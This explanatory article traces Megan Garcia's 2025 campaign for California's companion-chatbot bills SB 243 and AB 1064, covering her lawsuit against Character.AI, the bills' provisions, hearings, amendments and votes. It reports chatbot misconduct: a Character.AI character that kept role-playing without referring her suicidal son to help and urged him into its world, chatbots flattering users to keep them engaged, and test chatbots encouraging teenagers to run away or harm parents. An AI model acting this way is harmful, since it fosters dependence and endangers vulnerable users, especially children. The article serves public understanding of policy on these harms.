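# Megan Garcia's advocacy for California's companion-chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064

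## Who Megan Garcia is and what the two bills first proposed

Megan Garcia is a Florida lawyer who campaigned in 2025 for two California bills on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversation and can sustain a relationship with a user. Her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people create digital characters and talk to them. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. Legislators narrowed both bills during the year, and on 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

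### The lawsuit

Garcia was already suing Character.AI and Google when the bills were introduced. She had filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots*, she alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed her son's mental health, and that the company neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbots. In January 2025, Character.AI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a ruling for the parents would violate users' right to free speech. Opponents of both bills later raised free-speech objections too.

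On 7 January 2026, a court filing disclosed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a "settlement in principle" that also covered other families' suits, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. No later developments have been reported, and Garcia's account of what the chatbot did to her son remains an allegation untested at trial, although legislators in Sacramento cited it from the start.

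### What a companion chatbot is, and what the law already covered

SB 243 needed a definition of companion chatbots that covered Character.AI but not the bot on an airline's help page. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, sets out a version with three parts: the system gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language; it can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-seeming traits; and it can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. A customer service bot answers a question about a refund and the exchange ends, whereas a companion chatbot carries over what it has learned about the user from one conversation to the next. On Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, users can choose the kind of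 relationship they want, and some options, such as spouse, cost extra.

The line is harder to draw for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview is meeting a "social need". The committee's staff answered that they meant the term as the psychologist Abraham Maslow used it, for the need to belong that friends, partners and family usually fill. A mock interview would not normally count. But the staff wanted the definition to include ChatGPT, because people had demonstrably formed attachments to it. The definition does so by covering systems "capable of" meeting social needs, regardless of how companies market them. The April version of AB 1064 used a slightly different test. It covered systems that their makers intended to meet social needs, or that people would foreseeably use that way.

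In early 2025, California had no law aimed at companion chatbots. The nearest was a 2018 statute that forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable. Character.AI's users were not buying goods from its characters or taking voting advice, and an openly artificial character could still foster dependence. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis of SB 243 for an April hearing, that courts had blocked two broader child-safety laws. One restricted "addictive feeds", but its definition relied on media that users generate or share, which poorly fits a private conversation with a machine. The other, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, imposed duties on online services that children were likely to use.

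### SB 243: rules for the conversation

Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025 and named Setzer's case among his reasons. The bill at first covered only minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*, a summary of that first text, mentions neither a crisis protocol (a set procedure for handling talk of suicide or self-harm) nor a private right of action (an injured person's right to sue under the law). By 28 March, after two rounds of amendments, the bill included both, and its duties extended to users of any age.

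| Duty on the operator | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and excessive engagement | Take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and any encouragement of increased use |
| Reminders | Tell users regularly that the chatbot is not human | Tell them at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | None in Digital Policy Alert's summary | Have a protocol, and publish its details, before any chatbot engages with users |
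| Annual report | Report suicidal ideation among minors, including attempted and completed suicides, to the state health services department | Report how often users expressed suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised it, to the Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Audits | Submit to regular third-party audits | Submit to regular independent audits and publish a summary |
| Suitability warning | Warn minors and their parents | Warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
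| Private right of action | None in Digital Policy Alert's summary | Face suits for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

An "operator" here is the company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. Extending the duties to all users addressed an early criticism from Gus Stevenson, who advises technology companies on young users. He told the California Globe that children would tick a box declaring themselves over 18, as Symon reported in *Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate* (2025). A reminder shown to every user does not depend on declared age. Stevenson also thought that users would click such a reminder away, and the amendments did nothing about that.

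The rule on rewards targeted compulsive use. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics compared unpredictable rewards to techniques that other digital products had long used to keep people coming back. The Assembly committee gave the example of a chatbot sending an unprompted "I miss you" to a user who has gone quiet. The rule's second half reached much further, since almost any feature that people enjoy encourages them to use a product more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this restricted speech and would fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In its view, no one had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience.

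Reminders were meant to keep users aware that they were talking to software. TechNet's coalition called them unnecessary for general-purpose models, which few people mistake for a person. The committee's staff replied that the bill addressed emotional entanglement as well as deception. That is a fair defence of the bill as a whole, but it weakens the case for reminders, because someone can know that a character is artificial and still depend on it. The Minnesota Attorney General had reported in February 2025 that chatbots' design conveyed a misleading "humanness" despite reminders inside the product.

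The crisis protocol was the duty that most closely addressed Garcia's complaint that nobody offered her son help. It had to include a referral to a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The committee's commentary also described immediately interrupting the conversation, but the provisions the committee listed did not require this. The July provisions also did not require an operator to alert a parent, the other failure Garcia alleged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but objected that the requirement was too vague for an operator to tell what protocol would be sufficient.

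Outsiders had no way of knowing how often these conversations went wrong, and the reports and audits were meant to address that. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, endorsed SB 243 on 3 February largely because reporting would show paediatricians, parents and policymakers the scale of the harm. Separate counts of how often chatbots and users raised suicide would help to distinguish a product that attracts people in distress from one that introduces the subject itself. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill didn't tell the health department how to use the reports, and suggested another recipient and an explicitly independent auditor. Padilla had made both changes by July. The trade groups objected to the cost. The Assembly committee's staff answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected talk of self-harm and so could presumably count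 it, and that outside audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework".

SB 243 included a private right of action so that enforcing these duties would not depend on a state official. TechNet wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the bill and warned of lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a notice due every three hours. The bill also left other legal duties and remedies in place, so a negligence and product liability suit like Garcia's could have gone ahead alongside a claim under SB 243.

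No outside organisation sponsored the bill. Its registered supporters in April were the paediatricians, Common Sense Media, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. Garcia spoke for it at a news conference that month. StateScoop reported that she joined Padilla at another on 8 July, along with Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that also backed the bill. The July analysis did not list Common Sense Media as a supporter, but such lists record only the positions registered for one hearing, so its absence is weak evidence of a change in position.

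### AB 1064: rules for the product

Common Sense Media sponsored Bauer-Kahan's bill and supported it more strongly than SB 243. James Steyer, the group's founder, called it "the most significant legislation ever introduced" to protect young users of AI, in a release that Contra Costa News carried. The Organization for Social Media Safety, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Transparency Coalition were also early backers, and the paediatricians had joined by April.

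The first text, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), dates from 20 February. It applied to any AI system that children were meant to use or were highly likely to use, including school software as well as chatbots. A nine-member LEAD for Kids Standards Board would write criteria for weighing foreseeable harm to children against a product's benefits. Board members could have no financial interest in the companies the board regulated. Each developer would then register its product, assess the risk level itself and send the assessment to the board. It would also have to publish a label explaining the product, report incidents of harm within 30 days and submit to independent audits.

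Bauer-Kahan took the idea of risk tiers from the European Union's AI Act. By the April hearing, for which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the four tiers looked like this:

| Tier | Test | Named examples | Extra duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Foreseeable harm likely outweighs the benefits | Certain companion chatbots, social scoring, most emotion detection, scraping images of children's faces | Take reasonable steps to keep children out |
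| High | Benefits may outweigh the harm | Assessing or disciplining pupils, targeting advertisements at children | Assess the product before and after release |
| Moderate | Benefits reasonably outweigh the harm | None | None |
| Low | Few foreseeable harms, if any | None | None |

Under the April wording, a companion chatbot fell into the prohibited tier if it could foreseeably attempt to give a child mental health therapy, cause a harmful and lasting emotional attachment, or manipulate the child into harmful behaviour. The February draft had covered chatbots "likely" to create an ongoing attachment of any kind, so the April wording lowered the required likelihood but added the requirement that the attachment be harmful. A use that was strictly necessary for a child's health or safety fell into the high-risk tier instead, so the committee's staff concluded that "no AI product is truly banned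 under the bill".

The April text also loosened the rule on training data. The February version required developers to get written consent from a parent or guardian before training an AI system on a child's personal information. The April version prohibited only knowing or reckless use without consent. It also took its consent procedure from California's general privacy law, which lets teenagers authorise the sale of their own data and requires a parent's consent only for children under 13.

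The Attorney General could seek $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue for damages, including punitive damages. The trade groups argued that the bill left "harm" so vague that one parent might sue over Ayn Rand and another over Karl Marx, and that cautious companies would bar minors from using AI altogether. They also called the mental health concern a moral panic, but conceded that no study of the kind they cited had looked at chatbots directly. The committee's staff replied that companion chatbots had been "shown" to carry potentially deadly risks. Their main evidence was Garcia's lawsuit and one from Texas, both then pending, so neither side had much research to support its position. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the committee, so its analysis of the bill was not fully neutral.

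### Conduct and access

SB 243 set rules for how a chatbot behaves with its users, while AB 1064 limited which products children could be offered. Under the July version of SB 243, a 14-year-old could keep using a companion app but would see a notice at the start and again after three hours, and a crisis line if they talked about self-harm. Under AB 1064, the developer would first have to assess whether the chatbot could foreseeably foster a harmful attachment in a child and, if so, take reasonable steps to keep the child from using it.

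SB 243 protected adults as well as children and could work without developers knowing anyone's age, whereas AB 1064 could not work unless developers had some way to tell children from adults. SB 243 wrote its duties into the statute, while AB 1064 left most of the detail to a board that did not yet exist. By April, the board's deadline for writing the rules had moved from January 2027 to January 2028. The two bills were compatible, because if AB 1064 kept a chatbot from children, its adult users would still get the reminders and crisis protocol that SB 243 required.

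## Garcia's testimony to the legislature, April to July 2025

The news organisation CalMatters has a database of state hearings, and its page *Megan Garcia* lists three appearances in 2025. Garcia spoke for SB 243 before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 8 April, for AB 1064 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 29 April, and for SB 243 again before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 8 July. The main witnesses at both SB 243 hearings had two minutes each.

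Before the hearing on 8 April, Garcia also appeared with Padilla at a press conference, which Pluribus News covered in *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*. Padilla said that companies could not use children as "guinea pigs" for new products. Mikey Hothi of Common Sense Media compared companion chatbots to social media, which in his view had harmed young people for over a decade while legislators did too little. In an emailed response, a Character.AI spokesperson said that the company took users' safety "very seriously", gave minors a separate model from the one adults used, and welcomed working with legislators. The company did not send a witness to any of the three hearings to answer Garcia's allegations about its product.

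### How her argument ran

In CalMatters' transcript of the April hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), Garcia says that her son told several chatbot characters he was thinking of suicide. She says that none of them alerted his parents or the authorities, that no crisis hotline appeared on the screen, and that the character he was talking to stayed in its role and continued the conversation. In July she added that the character never told him it was an AI. She also said this at a press conference that day, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025).

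The published messages mostly support Garcia's account. In New York Times excerpts reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the character objects when her son mentions suicide, but only in role, as a fictional person who would miss him, and it doesn't refer him to anyone. Garcia's statement that it offered no help is a little too broad if discouragement counts as help, but her point about the missing referral holds for those excerpts. They are a small part of months of conversations.

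She then attributed the failure to how companies design these products, saying in July that chatbots were made to "gain a human's trust and to encourage further engagement", which was the opposite of sending a user elsewhere for help. Padilla cited a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked heavy daily use to loneliness, dependence and less socialising, though this is a correlation and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The Assembly committee gave a more direct explanation in its analysis, attributing chatbots' tendency to flatter users to training that rewards replies people like in the short term. Such training could lead a chatbot to keep a distressed user talking without anyone at the company having chosen that result.

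Garcia also testified that parents had no warning. At the July hearing, she said that Google's and Apple's app stores listed Character.AI as safe for children of 12 and over when her son used it (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). TechNet's witness, who spoke next for the opposition, did not dispute this. A parent who sees that rating has little reason to suspect the app, and the conversations are private. Garcia said that parents do what they can to protect children from "known harms", but that legislators have to make sure safety requirements bind companies (Transparency Coalition, *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*, 2025).

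Bauer-Kahan had made a similar argument in April, using cribs as an example. When she bought one, she knew the government had taken drop-side cribs off the market because they could strangle a baby, so she did not have to inspect it herself. The comparison suits AB 1064 better than SB 243, whose warning still left parents to judge whether a chatbot was suitable.

Garcia also anticipated the industry's usual complaint, saying in July that "our goal here is not to stifle innovation" but to make AI safe for all users, especially the most vulnerable. She told the committee that her son had wanted to build rockets and invent new ways to communicate, and that he could have been an innovator.

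### Whether a crisis protocol might have saved him

Garcia connected her story to SB 243 near the end of her July testimony. She said that if a law had required suicide protocols when her son was using the chatbot, "he might still be alive today". SB 243 applied to operators that made chatbots available in California, but the family lived in Florida, so her claim depends on either a similar law in Florida or a company changing its product everywhere in response to one state's law. It also depends on whether the software would have recognised the danger, what it would then have done, and how her son would have reacted.

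By Garcia's account, her son explicitly told more than one chatbot character that he wanted to take his life. The technology to recognize such statements existed by 2025. According to the Assembly committee's staff, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic detected them and routinely directed users to crisis services. In April, Senator Aisha Wahab, who has worked in technology, proposed a filter with "trigger words" that would immediately bring up a crisis number. Such a filter could miss indirect language, which is harder to recognize. Garcia also described the chatbot urging her son to join it in its artificial world, and messages like that need not mention suicide.

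In August 2025 the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that he had repeatedly disclosed his distress to ChatGPT and that this did not bring him to safety. The staff had named OpenAI as one of the companies already detecting users in distress and referring them to help. If the allegations are true, having such a system does not guarantee that a user will be kept safe.

The referral that SB 243 required would have gone only to the user, not to a parent, and a teenager could in principle dismiss the notice and return to the same character. According to Pluribus News, a New York bill from the same year would have made companies show hotline information to minors who expressed thoughts of self-harm and also block them from the companies' chatbots for three days.

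It is least clear how her son would have responded to a hotline notice. None of the main witnesses at the three hearings cited research on whether such a notice changes what a person in crisis does. Wahab, who supported the bill, said the safeguard "does not necessarily stop" vulnerable people from acting on their thoughts. It might also work less well on someone who trusts the character more than the notice. But if a notice had interrupted the role-play, Garcia's son would have seen that he was talking to software and that a person was available. Garcia says he got neither message.

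Her "might" is therefore reasonable, and nothing at the hearings supported a stronger word. She went further on 29 April, telling the Assembly Judiciary Committee that what happened was "absolutely avoidable". In July, she said that a law like SB 243 could prevent deaths by suicide. That general claim needs less proof than the one about her son, because it would be true if the notice led even a few of a platform's many users to call for help.

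### What she asked for in AB 1064

On 29 April Garcia was supporting a different remedy. According to CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, she said there should be no place where a child can express suicidal thoughts and get no help, where chatbots draw children into sexual role-play, or where a company uses what children confide to train its models and make money. SB 243's crisis protocol addressed the first of these concerns, but the bill then had no rule on sexual content or training data.

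She then said that AB 1064 would prohibit emotionally manipulative AI products for children, require a parent's consent before a company trained AI on a child's personal information, and make developers assess and report the level of risk. The prohibition mattered most for a case like her son's because it would keep a child from forming the attachment in the first place, whereas a crisis protocol works only after a user expresses distress. The ban would not have required the developer to detect suicidal language, though the developer would have had to know her son's age.

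Her summary made the consent rule sound more protective than it was in the April text, which would have let a 14-year-old agree to the use of his own data. Bauer-Kahan told the committee that the bill didn't "yet do much" beyond banning companion chatbots and AI therapists known to harm children and setting up a way to sort products by risk.

Tracy Pizzo Frey, an adviser to Common Sense Media who had founded the responsible AI programme at Google Cloud, testified beside Garcia. She said that in the group's tests companion chatbots had encouraged teenagers to leave school, run away from home and harm their parents. She also defended the proposed standards board, arguing that engineers make better products when they work with specialists in ethics, social science and human rights. Her testimony gave the committee evidence from beyond one family, but the tests came from the bill's sponsor and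 showed that chatbots could be led to say such things without measuring how often children heard them.

Garcia presented neither bill as complete. On 8 April she called SB 243 "an important first step" and said she did not expect it to be the final word. She particularly praised its crisis protocol, third-party audits and private right of action.

### Objections and replies

TechNet's witness in April, Dylan Hoffman, agreed that products built to imitate human relationships needed guardrails. He objected to the words "capable of" in the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, which brought in general-purpose systems, and wanted the bill to cover only systems intended or "designed to" provide companionship. In July his colleague Robert Boykin asked whether a homework helper or a wellness check-in tool would count, and complained that the bill's author had rejected TechNet's amendments.

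Assemblymember Chris Ward replied that a product's effects mattered more than its label: "It's not about what it is, it's about what it's doing." This answers the proposal to judge products by the company's intentions, since a user can become attached to a general assistant whatever its maker intended. It does not fully answer Boykin's question about the homework helper, because a company still has to know before launch whether the law covers its product. Padilla said he would keep refining the definitions.

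Aodhan Downey of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, made a similar complaint about AB 1064. He repeated the earlier point that "harmful" was too vague and added that the bill did not define "ongoing emotional attachment." He also objected that the new board could keep adding to the list of prohibited products and could force developers to put confidential information in a public registry. He too warned that many companies would respond by barring minors from AI services entirely.

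None of the legislators who spoke answered that last point directly. The bill was meant to keep children away from companion chatbots that foster harmful attachments, but the worry is more serious for tutoring software and other useful products, which a cautious company might withdraw from children to avoid being sued. Assemblymember John Harabedian said he had heard many reasons why the bill was imperfect but no alternative that would protect children. Bauer-Kahan invited opponents to send her specific changes to the wording.

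The other main objection was to private lawsuits. TechNet repeated its call for a single public enforcer, which companies could ask for guidance. Chris Micheli, for the Civil Justice Association of California, a group that campaigns against what it regards as excessive litigation, noted that the Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments had limited private suits under AB 1064 to high-risk and prohibited products. He still thought such suits were unnecessary when the Attorney General could enforce the law, particularly since they allowed punitive damages. He also said that a minimum penalty of $25,000 did not distinguish between good and bad actors, and that the bill let the board make decisions that belonged in statute.

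Two senators who usually disliked private rights of action made an exception for SB 243. Anna Caballero said that such rights could let lawyers take advantage of small businesses, but that this harm was serious enough to justify one. She also asked why the state didn't "just ban the darn thing". Akilah Weber Pierson, a doctor, thought the threat of lawsuits might push companies to put safety ahead of profit. At a later hearing on 15 July, Padilla conceded that the state courts were "on the verge of collapse", but said that victims needed a remedy specific to this harm, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

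In July, Assemblymember Liz Ortega read out a passage from TechNet's opposition letter about the cost of verifying users' ages and asked Boykin for a figure. He did not have one, and she told him to bring figures for the cost and the companies' profits next time. Josh Lowenthal, who was chairing, pointed out that SB 243 did not require age verification, and Padilla confirmed this.

The free-speech objection was harder to dismiss. At the April press conference Padilla said, "I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally." By 8 July he was telling the Assembly committee that his office was working with Judiciary Committee staff on whether the bill could survive strict scrutiny, and a week later he said he had tried to tailor the language narrowly. According to the Daily Journal, the staff's analysis 
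cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. SB 243 also required companies to file reports, including counts of conversations about suicide. Those counts were less demanding than an account of moderation policies, but a court could still treat them as compelled speech.

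CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) relied on *Brown v. EMA* to oppose AB 1064. In that 2011 case, the US Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. The group argued that children have their own right to receive information and that the bill would interfere with it. This challenge was more basic than complaints about wording, because the bill's central purpose was to limit what children could use.

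### The votes

The opposition did not stop either bill from April to July. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses record the votes on SB 243, and the office's analysis of AB 1064 gives that bill's June and July vote counts.

| Date in 2025 | Bill | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | SB 243 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 29 April | AB 1064 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Passed |
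| 30 April | SB 243 | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 |
| 23 May | SB 243 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 2 June | AB 1064 | Full Assembly | 59–12 |
| 3 June | SB 243 | Full Senate | 28–5 |
| 8 July | SB 243 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 |
| 15 July | SB 243 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 July | AB 1064 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11–1 |

At the July hearing, Lowenthal told Garcia that her advocacy was working, and he and Gail Pellerin asked to become co-authors of SB 243. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, voted against the bill, then changed her vote to aye before the hearing ended. She gave no reason. Roger Niello, her counterpart on the Senate Judiciary Committee, voted for SB 243 in committee and on the Senate floor, but cast the committee's only vote against AB 1064.

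## How both bills were narrowed and why groups left SB 243

On 27 August 2025, Padilla wrote to every California legislator about the death of Adam Raine. He put "preventing addictive engagement patterns" first among SB 243's safeguards and argued that the bill had to keep covering general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). He also quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Eight days later, he amended the bill, removing the rule on addictive engagement but keeping ChatGPT covered.

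### The September amendments to SB 243

The July text gave nearly all of its protections to every user, according to the summary for Assembly members in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The 4 September text reserved several of those protections for users the operator knows are minors, and it became law unchanged as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025, as enacted |
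|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | All users, at the start of each interaction | Known minors; other users only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human |
| Reminder every three hours | All users | Known minors only, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Knowledge of age | Irrelevant to the operator's duties | Duties towards minors apply only if the operator "knows" the user is one |
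| Unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
| Third-party audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also some other business tools, video game bots and smart speakers, on conditions |
| Annual report | No delayed start | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |

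People who choose a fantasy character from a menu generally know that it is software, so the operator of such an app may no longer have to give adult users any notice of this. TechNet had wanted something close to this for general-purpose models. The change was probably not the most damaging one, given the doubts about whether such notices prevent dependence.

The knowledge standard matters more because a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth is treated as an adult, without the reminders or the protection from sexual content that known minors get, until the operator learns otherwise. The bill gave operators no reason to find out. The July text didn't have this problem because it covered all users.

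Dropping the rewards rule removed the only part of SB 243 that dealt directly with the methods companies use to keep people talking, which Garcia had blamed in her testimony. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had also made its strongest free-speech objection to that rule, so removing it may have made the law easier to defend in court.

The analysis that Assembly members received with the new text, also titled the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), described the audits as "replaced" by self-reporting. "Replaced" is generous, because the July bill had required both. The reports also became less informative. Operators would no longer count how often a chatbot raised suicide, only how often they had referred a user to a crisis service, and would describe their procedures. A platform that fails to notice distressed users will issue few referrals and report a reassuringly low number. The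 amendments also required operators to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", but without an auditor, people outside the company would find it hard to check those measurements.

The new exemptions were narrow. A video game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, so a character that chats about a player's bad day at school would still be covered. A smart speaker is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

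Parts of the bill did not change, including the private right of action and the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The crisis protocol still applied to users of any age, and its new wording also covered the chatbot's own output about suicide and self-harm. Of the three features Garcia had praised in April, only the audits were removed.

### Why supporters withdrew

Sacha Haworth, executive director of Tech Oversight California, withdrew her group's support for the bill in *SB 243* (2025), a letter to Padilla dated 7 September. She objected to the weaker protections, the exemptions, the end of independent audits and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. On the protections, she wrote that the sexual-content rule set "the lowest possible bar", and that operators had a history of ignoring children's ages under an actual-knowledge standard. Her complaints match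 the bill's text, except that she overstated the exemptions by writing as though video games and Amazon's Alexa products had been exempted outright.

Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support days before the final votes, according to letters circulating in the Legislature that Lima-Strong (2025) described in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The paediatricians wanted key protections restored, including the audits, and warned that without them the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture". Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, dropped its support too, and its founder, Julie Scelfo, blamed "dirty tricks" by technology companies.

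Haworth went further, calling the amended bill "worse than doing nothing", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*, which summarised a Sacramento Bee report. That claim needs an explanation of why a few protections would leave people worse off than none.

The critics objected partly because they thought the bill would falsely reassure parents. The paediatricians feared that it would "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". A parent who hears that California now regulates chatbots might stop checking how their child uses one. Garcia's experience with the app stores' age rating makes this plausible, but neither group offered evidence that parents react to laws this way. SB 243 also still required a warning that the product might not be suitable for minors, which should make parents more cautious.

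The groups' other reason for leaving was the precedent the bill would set, since legislators elsewhere often copy California and companies often apply its rules nationwide. James Steyer of Common Sense Media told Lima-Strong that a law passed in California "becomes the law of the United States". New York had enacted its own law in May 2025, requiring a crisis protocol and notices that the user is talking to AI. Child-safety advocates considered that law more protective than the amended SB 243, which other states might copy instead.

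Haworth also worried that the bill could "limit pathways to redress". The final text doesn't do so directly, because it kept the clause preserving every other legal duty and remedy. But a company might still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care by following the state's rules, and weaker rules would be easier to follow.

On balance, the critics showed that SB 243 had lost much of its force, but not that it would do net harm. Their argument that it was "worse than nothing" depended on how parents and other states would react, which nobody knew in September 2025. The three groups were also campaigning for AB 1064, so they had a tactical reason to play down the rival bill. If Newsom could sign SB 243 and say he had protected children, he would find it easier to veto the stricter AB 1064.

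### Padilla's defence

Padilla supported the amended bill without arguing that the amendments had improved it. He told Lima-Strong that he would "want the strongest possible protections we could have", but that no protection would exist unless the Legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it. He wanted rules that could take effect in January 2026. He said legislators had "missed a window" with social media and must not do so again. On the Senate floor, he called the safeguards a "bedrock for further regulation", according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

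The Legislature does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The July version had passed every committee easily, most recently by 13–1 in Assembly Appropriations on 29 August, according to LegiScan. Governor Newsom's support was less certain. He had vetoed SB 1047, the state's most sweeping AI safety bill, the year before. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong anonymously that Padilla's side had consulted Newsom's office on the recent amendments, and Padilla said he had been working "very collaboratively" with it. Newsom's office declined to comment. If the changes were needed to get Newsom's signature, Padilla's defence is a good one, though it does not explain why the audits had to be removed.

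The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) told senators that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. It listed three remaining supporters on 10 September: the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy. The psychiatrists' quoted letter praised the reporting of suicidal ideation detected among minors. The bill no longer required that reporting, so the letter is weak evidence of what they thought of the final text.

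### How AB 1064 shrank

Bauer-Kahan's bill lost even more of its original text. In April, Garcia had described it as including a ban on manipulative products, a consent rule for training data and risk assessments. Only a version of the ban reached the governor.

The standards board and its risk assessments were cut first. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) show that by mid-August a ban on certain products for children had replaced them. The consent rule had become a flat ban on knowingly or recklessly using a child's personal information to train those products.

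Five trade groups criticized this version on 18 August in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025). They gave the example of a parent who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem and types in a 10-year-old's date of birth. If the company trained on that conversation, it might be breaking the law. To avoid this, it would have to search its data for anything about a child. That is a practical difficulty, but a company could also avoid it by not training on users' conversations.

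In the same letter, the groups estimated that the bill could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in lost tax revenue. They took forecasts of how much AI would add to the economy and assumed that California would miss the main gains because the bill would effectively ban most practical AI tools. The bill covered children's products and would have that effect only if read extremely broadly. In their cautious scenario, 2,000 AI jobs left the state and the loss was about $44 million a year, but they gave no evidence that those jobs would leave.

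On 5 September, Bauer-Kahan removed the training rule, the protection for employees who reported violations, and the bans on giving children social scores, assessing their emotions and scraping images of their faces. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) said the changes were meant to cut costs and focus on the most urgent harms. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's final vote, said the provisions were deleted because they had "raised opposition concerns". The groups that had left SB 243 over concessions to industry continued to support AB 1064 despite the concessions in it. The difference was that AB 1064 kept its central restriction on what companies could offer children.

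### The "foreseeably capable" test

Under the final text, an operator could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 "unless the companion chatbot is not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These were:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
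- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against all of these

The bill no longer tested whether a chatbot could cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment." Its new definition of a companion chatbot, which drew on New York's law, partly overlapped with that test. A system met the definition only if it remembered the user, asked emotional questions unprompted and kept up a conversation about personal matters.

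Suppose a company offers 15-year-olds a character that meets this definition, and its testers find that after a couple of hours of role-play, the character starts praising users who skip meals. The company can now foresee that its product may encourage disordered eating, so it must either fix the fault or keep children out. It could not avoid this duty by never testing, because foreseeability ordinarily includes what a reasonable company would have expected. As in the earlier versions, the Attorney General could seek penalties even if no child had been hurt. SB 243 had no rule on eating disorders and would have left the character available.

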